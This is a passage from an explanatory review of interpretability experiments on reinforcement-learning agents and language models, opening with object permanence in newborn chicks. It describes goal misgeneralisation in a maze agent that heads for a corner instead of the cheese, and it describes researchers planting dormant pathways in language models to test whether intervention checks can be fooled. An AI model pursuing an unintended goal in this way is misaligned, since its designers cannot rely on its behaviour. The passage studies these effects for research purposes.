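Chicks pass some of these tests within days of hatching. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) investigated whether chicks learn this ability by watching objects disappear and reappear, in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a single virtual object, shown on display walls. They fed the chicks grain in transparent troughs because a heap of grain, unlike an object, doesn't keep a fixed shape. Newly hatched chicks become attached to a moving object and try to rejoin it, so they needed no training to approach the virtual object.

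In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days without seeing one object hide another. Then, whenever a chick walked up to the virtual object, two screens rose on either side of it. In some trials, the object moved behind one of the screens. In others, a screen slid across to cover the object and carried it back to the side. The object stayed hidden for two minutes and, because it was an image, gave off no smell or sound. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had carried it. The preference was weak in the second minute.

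In the second experiment, four chicks grew up watching the object go behind one of two screens and reappear from behind the same screen. Four others always saw it reappear from behind the opposite screen, which was evidence against object permanence. The two patterns were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples. The screens never came down during the tests, so the chicks could not learn the answer. All eight spent more of the first minute by the screen the object had gone behind than by the other screen.

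This is good evidence that the chicks did not learn their searching behaviour from seeing hidden objects reappear, although there were only four chicks in each group. It is less clear what produces the behaviour. A built-in tendency to approach the last place they saw the object would lead to the same choices in the second experiment. That tendency does not explain the trials in which a screen carried the object, but a chick attracted to whichever screen had just moved would also choose correctly in those. Experience can still affect the behaviour. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place developed impaired object permanence. They suggest that waves of activity in the retina before hatching may prepare the brain to expect continuous movement.

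A neural network that starts from random weights has no such preparation, but it may acquire something similar from training. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) describes Loci-Looped, a network that learns from video to predict the path of a temporarily hidden object. While the object is out of view, an internal loop lets the network continue from its own predictions. Some earlier models received ready-made object outlines. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that supplying such information solves the hard part of the problem for the network. Loci-Looped shows that a network can learn to track hidden objects, but because it predicts video and does not choose actions, it does not show that a policy would use this ability to reach a target.

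The chicks' unnatural world would make a useful test for a trained policy. If an agent learned to search behind the opposite screen, it would be going somewhere it had not just seen the object go, and the fraudsters' rule cannot explain that. A learned reaction such as "go to the other side" could also produce this behavior, so the experimenter would then need to change the layout.

### Keeping an old cue and updating an estimate

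Remembering where a target was is different from working out where it is now. Shchendrigin and colleagues designed two sets of tasks in which old information becomes wrong. In Endless T-Maze, an agent walks through a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, a cue indicates whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue replaces the previous one, so the agent has to remember the latest cue and discard the rest.

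One experiment compared several kinds of memory, including an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns when to erase what it has stored, and Fast and Forgetful Memory, whose stored traces fade at set rates. With five corridors, all ten steps long, the fading memory succeeded in every trial and the LSTM in 69%. When the corridor lengths varied randomly between one and ten steps, the LSTM always succeeded and the fading memory never did. The fading memory had apparently learned something tied to the fixed timing, so an occlusion test should vary the delay.

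To succeed, the LSTM only has to store "left" or "right" until the next junction, which is signal tracking with memory and doesn't require an estimate of the target.

The second set, Color-Cubes, comes closer to testing an estimate. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid must find three coloured cubes in turn, while cubes other than the current target sometimes jump to new squares. The agent sees the cubes' colours at the start of each round, and in the medium version it sees them again after a jump. In the hardest version it sees only the new positions after a jump and must work out which cube moved. For example, if it remembers red at (1, 1), blue at (4, 2) and green at (3, 5), then sees cubes at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4), green must have moved to (2, 4). An agent that only keeps old cues would still look for green at (3, 5).

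Every agent scored zero on both the medium and the hardest versions, but this does not show that the agents were unable to update an estimate, since they may have failed at another part of the task. Even on the easiest version, with one cube and one target, the LSTM succeeded in only 52% of trials, though the other kinds of memory succeeded in all of them. A version with three cubes whose colours stayed visible would test whether the agents could do the rest of the task, as the visible rewards do in Animal-AI.

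Recurrent agents can learn to return to places they cannot see. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid with scattered food patches. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around it. Agents without memory soon died, but recurrent agents explored each new world in loops from their starting point, then began moving directly between patches they had already found. They preferred patches that they had visited recently or that had provided more food.

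The designers had also trained the network to report its own position relative to the start, which improved performance in the largest worlds. An agent that returns to a patch may have stored the patch's position or only a route to it. To tell which, an experimenter could block the usual route and remove the food while the agent is elsewhere. An agent that had stored the patch's position should take a new route to the empty patch and search there.

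## Ways of intervening on a network's internal activity

An experimenter can edit a network's activity directly instead of inferring from behaviour what the agent has stored. There are several ways to do this, and they support different conclusions.

### Five edits to one channel

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with cheese on square 1, 2, 4 or 5. One layer of its network contains a channel (a grid of activations laid out like the scene), with one activation per square. The activation is 5 on the cheese's square and 1 everywhere else. With the cheese on square 5, the channel's activity is

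h = (1, 1, 1, 1, 5)

Later layers use this activity in two ways. They compare the two sides of the corridor:

D = (h₄ + h₅) − (h₁ + h₂)

The agent goes right if D is positive, left if it is negative, and in a random direction if it is zero. The later layers also add up all five activations, and the agent stands still if the total is below 6, as it is in an empty corridor. With the cheese on square 5, the total is 9 and D is 4, so the agent goes right.

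*Zero ablation* sets every activation in the channel to zero:

ĥᵢ = 0 for every square i

The total falls to 0 and the agent stands still, so its behaviour depends on the channel. But the agent may have lost either the cheese's position or the signal to move. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. This channel never produces a zero by itself.

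*Mean ablation* replaces the activity with its average over N sample inputs:

ĥ = (1/N) Σₙ h(xₙ)

If the cheese is on each of its four squares equally often, the average is (2, 2, 1, 2, 2). The total is still 9, so the agent still moves, but D is 0 and no longer indicates where the cheese is, so the agent sets off in a random direction.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging deletes only the information that varies between inputs. Suppose the cheese had been on square 5 in three runs out of four and on square 1 in the fourth. The average would be (2, 1, 1, 1, 4) and D would be 2, so the agent would always go right and still find the cheese 75% of the time. A small effect may therefore mean only that the target was usually in the same area.

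*Resampling* uses the activity from another input, x′:

ĥ = h(x′)

If the channel's activity is replaced with activity from a run with the cheese on square 2, D becomes −4 and the agent goes left. If the replacement comes from a different-looking corridor that also had cheese on square 5, the agent still goes right. Together, these results show that the channel affects behaviour specifically through the cheese's position. Not every change of position should change the action, since the agent should also go right when the cheese is on square 4. Mini and colleagues made this comparison for the channels that follow the cheese in their maze network.

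*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining networks, distinguishes swaps that test whether a component is necessary from swaps in the other direction, which test whether it is sufficient. Putting the channel's activity from the empty corridor into a run with cheese stops the agent, so the channel is necessary for the approach. The reverse swap sends the agent right in the empty corridor, so the channel is also sufficient.

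*Clamping* fixes the activity in one region, S, at a chosen value c and leaves the rest alone:

ĥᵢ = c if i is in S, and ĥᵢ = hᵢ otherwise

Clamping square 1 at 7 gives (7, 1, 1, 1, 5). D is −2, and the agent walks away from the real cheese.

The last method, a form of steering, adds the difference between two runs, A and B, multiplied by a strength α:

ĥ = h(x) + α [h(x_A) − h(x_B)]

If the cheese is on square 1 in run A and on square 5 in run B, subtracting run B's activity from run A's gives (4, 0, 0, 0, −4). Adding this difference once to the original activity, (1, 1, 1, 1, 5), gives (5, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the agent goes left.

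| Edit, with the cheese on square 5 | Resulting activity | First move | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | None | Behaviour depends on the channel |
| Set to the average | (2, 2, 1, 2, 2) | Random | Behaviour depends on something in the channel that varies between inputs |
| Resample, cheese on 2 | (1, 5, 1, 1, 1) | Left | The channel carries the target's position, if the next row also holds |
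| Resample, cheese on 5 in another corridor | (1, 1, 1, 1, 5) | Right | Other features of the corridor do not explain the change |
| Clamp square 1 at 7 | (7, 1, 1, 1, 5) | Left | The edit is enough to redirect the agent |
| Add the difference between two runs | (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Left | The edit is enough to redirect the agent |

The experimenter still needs two targets that swap positions, like the food and water on the line, to tell whether an edit changed the target estimate or the goal state.

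### Probes and the raw observation

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds a constant:

ŷ = w · h + b

Training chooses w and b so that ŷ matches the quantity of interest as closely as possible. In the corridor, this probe gives the cheese's square exactly:

ŷ = (h₁ + 2h₂ + 3h₃ + 4h₄ + 5h₅ − 15) / 4

However, the cheese is visible in the network's input image, so a probe trained on the image could also find it. High accuracy may mean only that the channel retains information from the input. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw image and compare the two probes' accuracy.

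Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared probes on raw pixels with probes on the activity of two networks that learn to predict the next frame of Atari games. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, a probe on one network's activity found the paddle's position almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9994. But a probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so the first result is almost no evidence of what the network had computed. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe on the network's activity scored 0.85 and the pixel probe scored −1.31, which is worse than always guessing the average. The network seems to make the ball's position easier to read, but a score that far below zero also suggests that the pixel probe overfitted its training frames, so the gap may exaggerate the network's contribution.

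A network can have a representation even when probes of its activity are no more accurate than the baseline probes. In the corridor, probes on the picture and on the channel could both be perfect, yet the channel controls where the agent goes. When the accuracies match, interventions are needed to settle the question. In *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, probes for an agent's current goal were accurate, but so were the baseline probes, and steering with the probes' weights did not make the agent pursue other goals.

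Larger probes can also learn the answer themselves. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies networks that control robots, tests for this by training probes of increasing size on both true and shuffled labels. If a larger probe improves equally on both, the improvement comes from the probe.

### Blinding a network to buzzsaws

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. Researchers trained a memoryless network to play it, then edited the network so that it could not detect certain hazards. They first looked for activity that strongly affected the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level, and found a direction v that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left. At every position in the image, they removed the part of the activity that lay along v:

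ĥ = h − [(v · h) / (v · v)] v

They made the edit by changing the next layer's weights, so it was permanent. The vector v lay almost entirely along one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as zeroing that channel. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
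|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edit for buzzsaws raised failures at buzzsaws about 34-fold and left other failures essentially unchanged. The edit for enemies moving left also raised failures at enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

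The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edited network failed much less often with the buzzsaws visible, so it must have had another way of detecting them.

These results show that the agent lost the ability to detect buzzsaws rather than a goal. The edited agent still finished about 87% of levels, so it was still heading for the coin and could run, jump and avoid enemies. The edit stopped later layers from receiving a signal that a buzzsaw was present, and the agent failed as it did when the buzzsaws were invisible.

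Failure counts alone would not show whether an edited agent had stopped detecting buzzsaws, because an agent that detected them but no longer avoided them would hit them too. If the network's estimate of its chance of success still fell as a buzzsaw approached, the network would still be detecting it. Similarly, an agent that walks past the coin after an edit may no longer seek coins, or may no longer detect them. To show that the agent had lost the goal, the experimenter would need evidence that it still used the coin's position for something else.

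### Backups and counterweights

An ablation can have little effect because another part of the network does the same job. Suppose the corridor agent has a second channel with the same activity, which later layers use only when the first gives no direction. Replacing one channel's activity with its average doesn't change the agent's behavior, but doing this to both channels makes the agent choose at random.

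Much of the recent evidence on backups comes from language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help the model choose "Mary". The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" was 2.57 on its internal scale, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight documented backup heads made up for the loss. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

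To control for hidden backups, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each remaining head before and after removing the three main heads. They ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. Known backups ranked above other heads in about 94% of comparisons. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar overall damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

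*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead attributes much of this apparent repair to components that stop opposing the deleted signal. In each of four language models asked whether statements were true or false, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Many other components opposed these neurons even in the intact model, in proportion to the neurons' signal. Deleting the signal also removes this opposition, so the behaviour partly survives without any new component switching on.

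Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal, λ, to test whether components acted as backups that switch on or as standing counterweights. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. A backup should do nothing until the signal becomes weak enough, whereas a counterweight should change steadily with the signal. They fitted straight lines to the results at three strengths, and the lines predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights.

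On this scale, the usual ablations are arbitrary doses. In the corridor, the activation for square 5 is 5 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere, so setting it to a value *u* gives

λ = (u − 3) / 2

Setting the activation to its average of 2 is a dose of −0.5, while setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, which more than reverses the signal.

The two accounts differ on whether the compensating components were already active, but on either account a small drop after one ablation doesn't show that the ablated part matters little. An experimenter should also ablate the other candidates, together and at several strengths.

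### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can give the network activity that no real input produces. Suppose the cheese is on square 4 and the experimenter adds the earlier difference vector, (4, 0, 0, 0, −4), which gives (5, 1, 1, 5, −3). D is then −4 and the agent goes left, so the steering appears to work. But the agent goes left only because the last activation is −3, a value that no corridor produces. If the experimenter raises that activation to 1, its normal minimum, D is 0 and the agent chooses at random.

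*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods shift a network's internal activity away from what it normally produces. One of these methods adds the average difference in activity between two kinds of input. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them.

An abnormal value can also make an ablation look more damaging than the loss of information would. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), this second effect is called spoofing, although the false information is inside the network and not in its surroundings. To reduce it, Li and Janson replace a component's activity with the constant that disturbs the output least on average:

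a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the normal output, M(x, a) is the output with the component held at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over inputs. On a sentence task like the one with Mary and John, this method did 11% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, 33% as much as averaging, and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods remove the component's information about the input, so the extra damage came from the values the other three put in its place.

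Resampling uses activity that occurred on a real input, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers it probably the most principled choice. Averaging can produce activity that no real input produces. For example, the corridor's average, (2, 2, 1, 2, 2), matches no position of the cheese. Resampling only part of a layer can still create an abnormal combination with the rest.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) shows how to control an experiment that swaps activity between inputs. The researchers exchanged one head's output between galaxies that differed in one measured property but had nearly the same redshift, the quantity the network was estimating. To check that the editing procedure itself caused no disturbance, they also gave 320 galaxies their own output back, and the predictions did not change at all.

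### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Sometimes an edit produces the expected behaviour through a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Suppose the corridor network has an extra unit that is silent unless the channel's total exceeds 9, and then pushes the agent left by the excess. With the cheese on square 5, the experimenter clamps square 1 at 4. The activity is (4, 1, 1, 1, 5), so D is 1, and the normal comparison would send the agent right, toward the real cheese. But the total is 12, so the extra unit subtracts 3 and the agent goes left. The experimenter might mistakenly conclude that the agent had responded to the false cheese.

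Holding the extra unit at 0, its value on every real input, reveals the problem because the agent then goes right. Checking the activations in this edit one at a time would miss it, since they are all between 1 and 5.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this kind of control by planting dormant pathways in four language models. They scored checks on how well they identified edits that had succeeded only because of a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of abnormality in the edited activity scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Another check kept later neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 across both of the study's tasks when the pathway had pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but between 0.39 and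 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of values was abnormal.

Searching for the most effective edit makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained a search on the "he" or "she" task with the more visible kind of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on that pathway.

Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was a grammar task in one model, where the share was about 30% when the search had to avoid the most obvious direction. This check would miss nearly all pathways that involve only abnormal combinations of individually normal activations.

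### Damage to movement

Zeroing the corridor channel stops the agent, which could be mistaken for the loss of its target. Similarly, an edit might make an agent in a maze bump into walls or turn at random, so it would reach the cheese less often even if it still represented the cheese's position perfectly.

One control is to test the edited agent where it must move normally but has no target to choose, such as a winding corridor with a single exit. If it gets stuck there, the edit has damaged more than the agent's information about the target's position. The CoinRun researchers similarly counted other failures, which stayed low after the buzzsaw edit. Another control is to ablate a different set of activations of the same size, or one that does the same overall damage, as Gong and colleagues did.

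Steering needs an equivalent control, because a large enough shift in any direction may change an agent's route. Zhang shifted a network's activity along the directions that probes had found, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This shows that the network is sensitive to those directions, but not that shifting activity along the "ball position" direction moves the predicted ball.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, added a probe's weights, w, to a puzzle-playing agent's activity, g, at chosen squares (x, y):

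g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w

One experiment compared the probe's weights with random vectors of about the same size as ways to make the agent take a long route instead of a short one. In the network's last layer, the probe's weights succeeded in 98.8% of levels and the random vectors in 27.8%. The random vectors' results varied widely, so a single random vector would have been a poor control.

A specific error is the most informative result, as with the walk to 23 on the line. If resampling activity from a run with the cheese on square 2 makes the agent go straight to square 2 and search there, damage to its movement cannot explain the error.

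## The maze-solving network and its cheese-tracking channels

Mini and colleagues used resampling, clamping and steering on one network, which guides a simulated mouse through mazes that each contain a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained it as one of a set of 15. It has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The network has no memory. At each step, it receives a 64 × 64 picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put.

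The mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to any square. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps, and each episode ended with a reward if the mouse reached the cheese. For the *n*th of the 15 networks, the cheese was on a random free square in the top-right *n* × *n* region of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the fifth network, whose training mazes were up to 25 squares wide and always had the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region.

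The size of this region affected what a network had to learn. When *n* was 1, the cheese was always on the same square, and the trained network goes there and never detours for cheese. When *n* was 5, going to the corner often wasn't enough, so the network had to use the cheese's position for at least the last few steps. Heading for the top right was still a good start in every training maze.

When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, and in a few mazes it reaches neither. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in new situations but pursues something its designers did not intend.

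### How the mouse chooses between cheese and corner

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes to find out whether the choice was predictable. They kept the mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner, and dropped those with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used three distances:

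- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance increased. On mazes left out of the fitting, the model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese", which is about 38% fewer errors.

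The cheese's distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two variables left accuracy at about 82%. This is unsurprising, because cheese near the corner is more like the cheese in training.

The effect of the third distance, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, is more surprising, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and an efficient policy would depend only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking. This is the least secure of the three effects. The two distances from the decision square tend to rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, using about 550 mazes for each, the effects of the other two distances had the same direction in every network. A longer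 straight-line distance from the decision square made cheese-seeking less likely in nine networks, had no effect in three, and made it more likely in one.

Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals that depend on context. The regression supports the dependence on context, since the network's choice is not random. It is weaker evidence that the network has goals, because a swimmer between two chemical sources also ends up at one or the other depending on their distances and strengths, and it may have no internal state that represents either source.

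The attraction to the corner is at least more than a habit of moving up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from the image, and in one maze the network still moved up with a probability of over 80%. They then built a maze in which the mouse could move either up or left, with left being the available path toward the corner. The network moved left with a probability of 96%, so it was evidently using the layout of the walls.

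Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse goes to the top-right corner as a step toward reaching the cheese. They put the mouse in that corner with the cheese at the bottom left. The probability that it would take the direct route to the cheese was below 10%, which counts against the idea. These tests used single mazes, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

Changing how training mazes are chosen can make corner-seeking less likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved that a corner-seeking policy can survive ordinary training, studied a remedy based on regret, the gap between a policy's score in a maze and the best possible score there. Suppose a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it is elsewhere, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. Its average regret is only 0.01, so the policy may survive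 training. If an adversary instead chooses the mazes where the mouse has the most regret, the cheese will be elsewhere in all of them, and the average regret will rise to 1.

They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its average score on any mix of the available mazes is within that same margin of the best possible. In their experiments, existing methods based on this idea produced corner-seeking less often than training on randomly sampled mazes, but did not always prevent it. The split between cheese and corner may therefore reflect how Langosco and colleagues trained this network more than how maze-solving networks behave in general.

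### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Grietzer, one of the researchers, looked through the channels whose activity changed when the cheese was absent. Mini and colleagues report that he found channel 55 has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse's attraction to cheese weakened slightly but reliably, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

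The small effect makes sense because other channels carry similar information. The researchers moved the cheese around, watched the activations, and found 11 channels, including channel 55, that visibly follow the cheese. This method would miss information spread across channels and not visible in any one of them.

Information about the cheese is available much earlier in the network. Trim and Grayston found no single channel in the first layer that responded specifically to the cheese. But when they grouped image positions by their activity across all the layer's channels, the positions around the cheese formed a recognisable group. The 11 channels may collect information that earlier layers already hold in a less convenient form.

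Mini and colleagues tested all 11 channels together by replacing their activity with activity from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

The gap between 11% and 40% shows that the cheese's position accounts for much of the channels' influence. The channels also carry something else that affects the mouse's behavior, since a pure position signal would have given 0% rather than 11%. In the other 60% of cases, the network may still have registered the false position, but that position may have been down the same branch as the real one or too far from the corner to attract the mouse. When the replacement activity came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, much as it often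 ignores real cheese that is far from the training region.

A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square, and did the same for 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Average change, same cheese position | Average change, random cheese position |
|---|---|---|
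| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed, as the hypothesis predicts. But the increase was modest, and most of their effect remained when the position stayed the same. Part of the reason may be that the average includes many corridor squares. The mouse has only one sensible move there, whatever it represents about the cheese, so its choices at forks are a more sensitive test.

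The random channels are also an imperfect control. The researchers suspect that the channels they selected have an unusually large influence on behaviour, so replacing them would disturb the network more than replacing random channels, whatever information they carry. A better control would use other channels whose replacement has the same overall effect.

### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

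If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, editing the channels should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a value they had chosen by hand using one maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The match is approximate because each activation covers an area about one and a half squares wide.

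The edit failed in some places, particularly far from the path between the starting corner and the top right. To measure this, the researchers calculated the *normalised path probability* of each square. If the direct path to a square takes *t* steps, this is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ is the probability that the policy takes the correct first step, p₂ the correct second step, and so on. It is an average probability per step, which makes near and distant squares comparable.

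In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average per-step probability of 0.647 over all the squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of 1.0 in each, gave 0.695. These figures are not the proportion of trials in which the mouse arrives. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). At 0.695, that chance doubles to about 2.6%. The mouse could still arrive more often than this, after pausing or taking a wrong turn.

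Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also has ways of following cheese outside the 11 channels. The edits may also be weaker because they imitate cheese poorly, since they put the same value in all 11 channels, while real cheese produces a particular pattern in each. Replacing the 11 channels' activations with those from a maze with cheese on the chosen square would supply the real patterns. If the mouse were still less attracted than it is to real cheese, the case for other mechanisms would be stronger.

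The researchers made these measurements in mazes without cheese to reduce variation, which also makes the results easier to interpret. In a maze with cheese, the edit might work by weakening the mouse's response to the real cheese, and the mouse might then pass through the edited area on its way to the corner. Without cheese, there is no such response to weaken, and only the edit distinguishes the chosen square from any other.

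A comparison between the edited network and the original is still necessary, because the mouse would visit squares on the way to the corner even without the edit. Mini and colleagues made this comparison in 100 mazes. Squares further from that path were harder to reach after the edit, but the edit raised the average path probability at every distance.

The mouse in these trials is approaching a target that exists only in its network's activity. This is the internal equivalent of a false odour source, and it shows that the later layers respond to these channels regardless of whether the rest of the image agrees with them. However, the researchers reapplied the edit at every step, so the network never had to retain the false position between steps, and could not have done so.

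### Two vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse by adding or subtracting the difference between two runs. They made the *cheese vector* by recording the layer's activity with the mouse at its starting square, first with the cheese in the picture and then without it:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

The researchers then subtracted v from the layer's activity at every step. At the starting square, this must have the same effect as removing the cheese, because h(with cheese) − v is exactly the activity without cheese. The effect isn't guaranteed at other squares, because the mouse's position in the picture has changed since they recorded v.

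Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect. In the earlier post on this work, Mini and colleagues report that adding random numbers of similar size instead made the policy partly incoherent, so the vector is not just a general disturbance. This control would have been more informative with random numbers small enough to leave the mouse's navigation intact.

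Turner, one of the researchers, repeated the procedure on the other networks in the set. Subtracting the vector reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all the networks that go out of their way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous when the training region was 2 × 2 and less clean when it was 14 × 14.

He also made a *top-right vector* by opening a corridor to the extreme top-right corner of a maze's grid, then subtracting the layer's activity in the original maze from its activity in the altered one. Adding this vector attracted the mouse to the top-right corner, including in a maze where it had previously stopped short. Subtracting the vector had no effect. Increasing the strength of the addition from 1 to 5 often changed little, but at 20 the mouse tended to go down and left. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

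Turner wrote that he did not know why each vector worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the corner's priority and that the top-right vector raises that priority. But if the vectors represented the strength of two desires, adding the cheese vector should increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector should reduce corner-seeking. The mouse ignores the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square, so cheese-seeking could have increased.

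The asymmetries are easier to explain if the vectors carry information about what is in the maze. Suppose later layers treat cheese as present on a square when an activation exceeds 3, and the activation is 5 with cheese and 1 without. The cheese vector is the difference, 4. Subtracting it from 5 gives 1, so the later layers treat the cheese as absent. Adding it to 5 gives 9, which is still above 3, so they treat the cheese as present, as they did before. Grietzer proposed much the same explanation after seeing the first results.

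The same reasoning may apply to the top-right vector, which is the difference between a picture with an open corridor and one without. Adding it could make the network respond as if a corridor led to the corner. Subtracting it from a maze without that corridor would remove something that wasn't there. This account also fits Turner's finding that a vector from a small maze could attract the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Small mazes fill only part of the picture, so a small maze's corner can be in the same position as a larger maze's interior squares.

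A researcher could test this explanation on the existing network in two ways. If it is right, adding a cheese vector in a maze with no cheese should attract the mouse to the square where the cheese was when the vector was recorded. In a maze that does have a corridor to the extreme corner, subtracting the top-right vector should weaken the mouse's attraction to that corner. If both edits still had no effect, the asymmetries would need another explanation.

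### Motivation or position

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the circuits that make the network seek cheese. A commenter on their post asked why they called this motivation, when the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The commenter pointed out that moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the cheese's location.

The researchers answered partly by defining their terms. They used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a location, which tracks the cheese when cheese is present. Under this definition, changing the agent's estimate of where the cheese is would count as changing its motivation. They added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually.

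This definition is consistent, but it counts both a wrong target estimate and a new goal state as a changed motivation, so it removes the distinction the reader was asking about.

Their other answer was that each channel might be a gate to its own cheese-seeking computation, since different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. This suggests that later layers use the channels differently, but the channels themselves may still carry only position, since several position signals could feed different computations.

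The reader replied that editing an agent's beliefs is an unreliable way to control it, because it is hard to predict what an agent that is intelligent enough and makes complicated plans will do with a given false belief. The reader would reserve the word "values" for whatever parts of an agent allow more dependable control. The researchers agreed that editing beliefs is unreliable, but said they were mainly interested in how motivation is built in trained networks.

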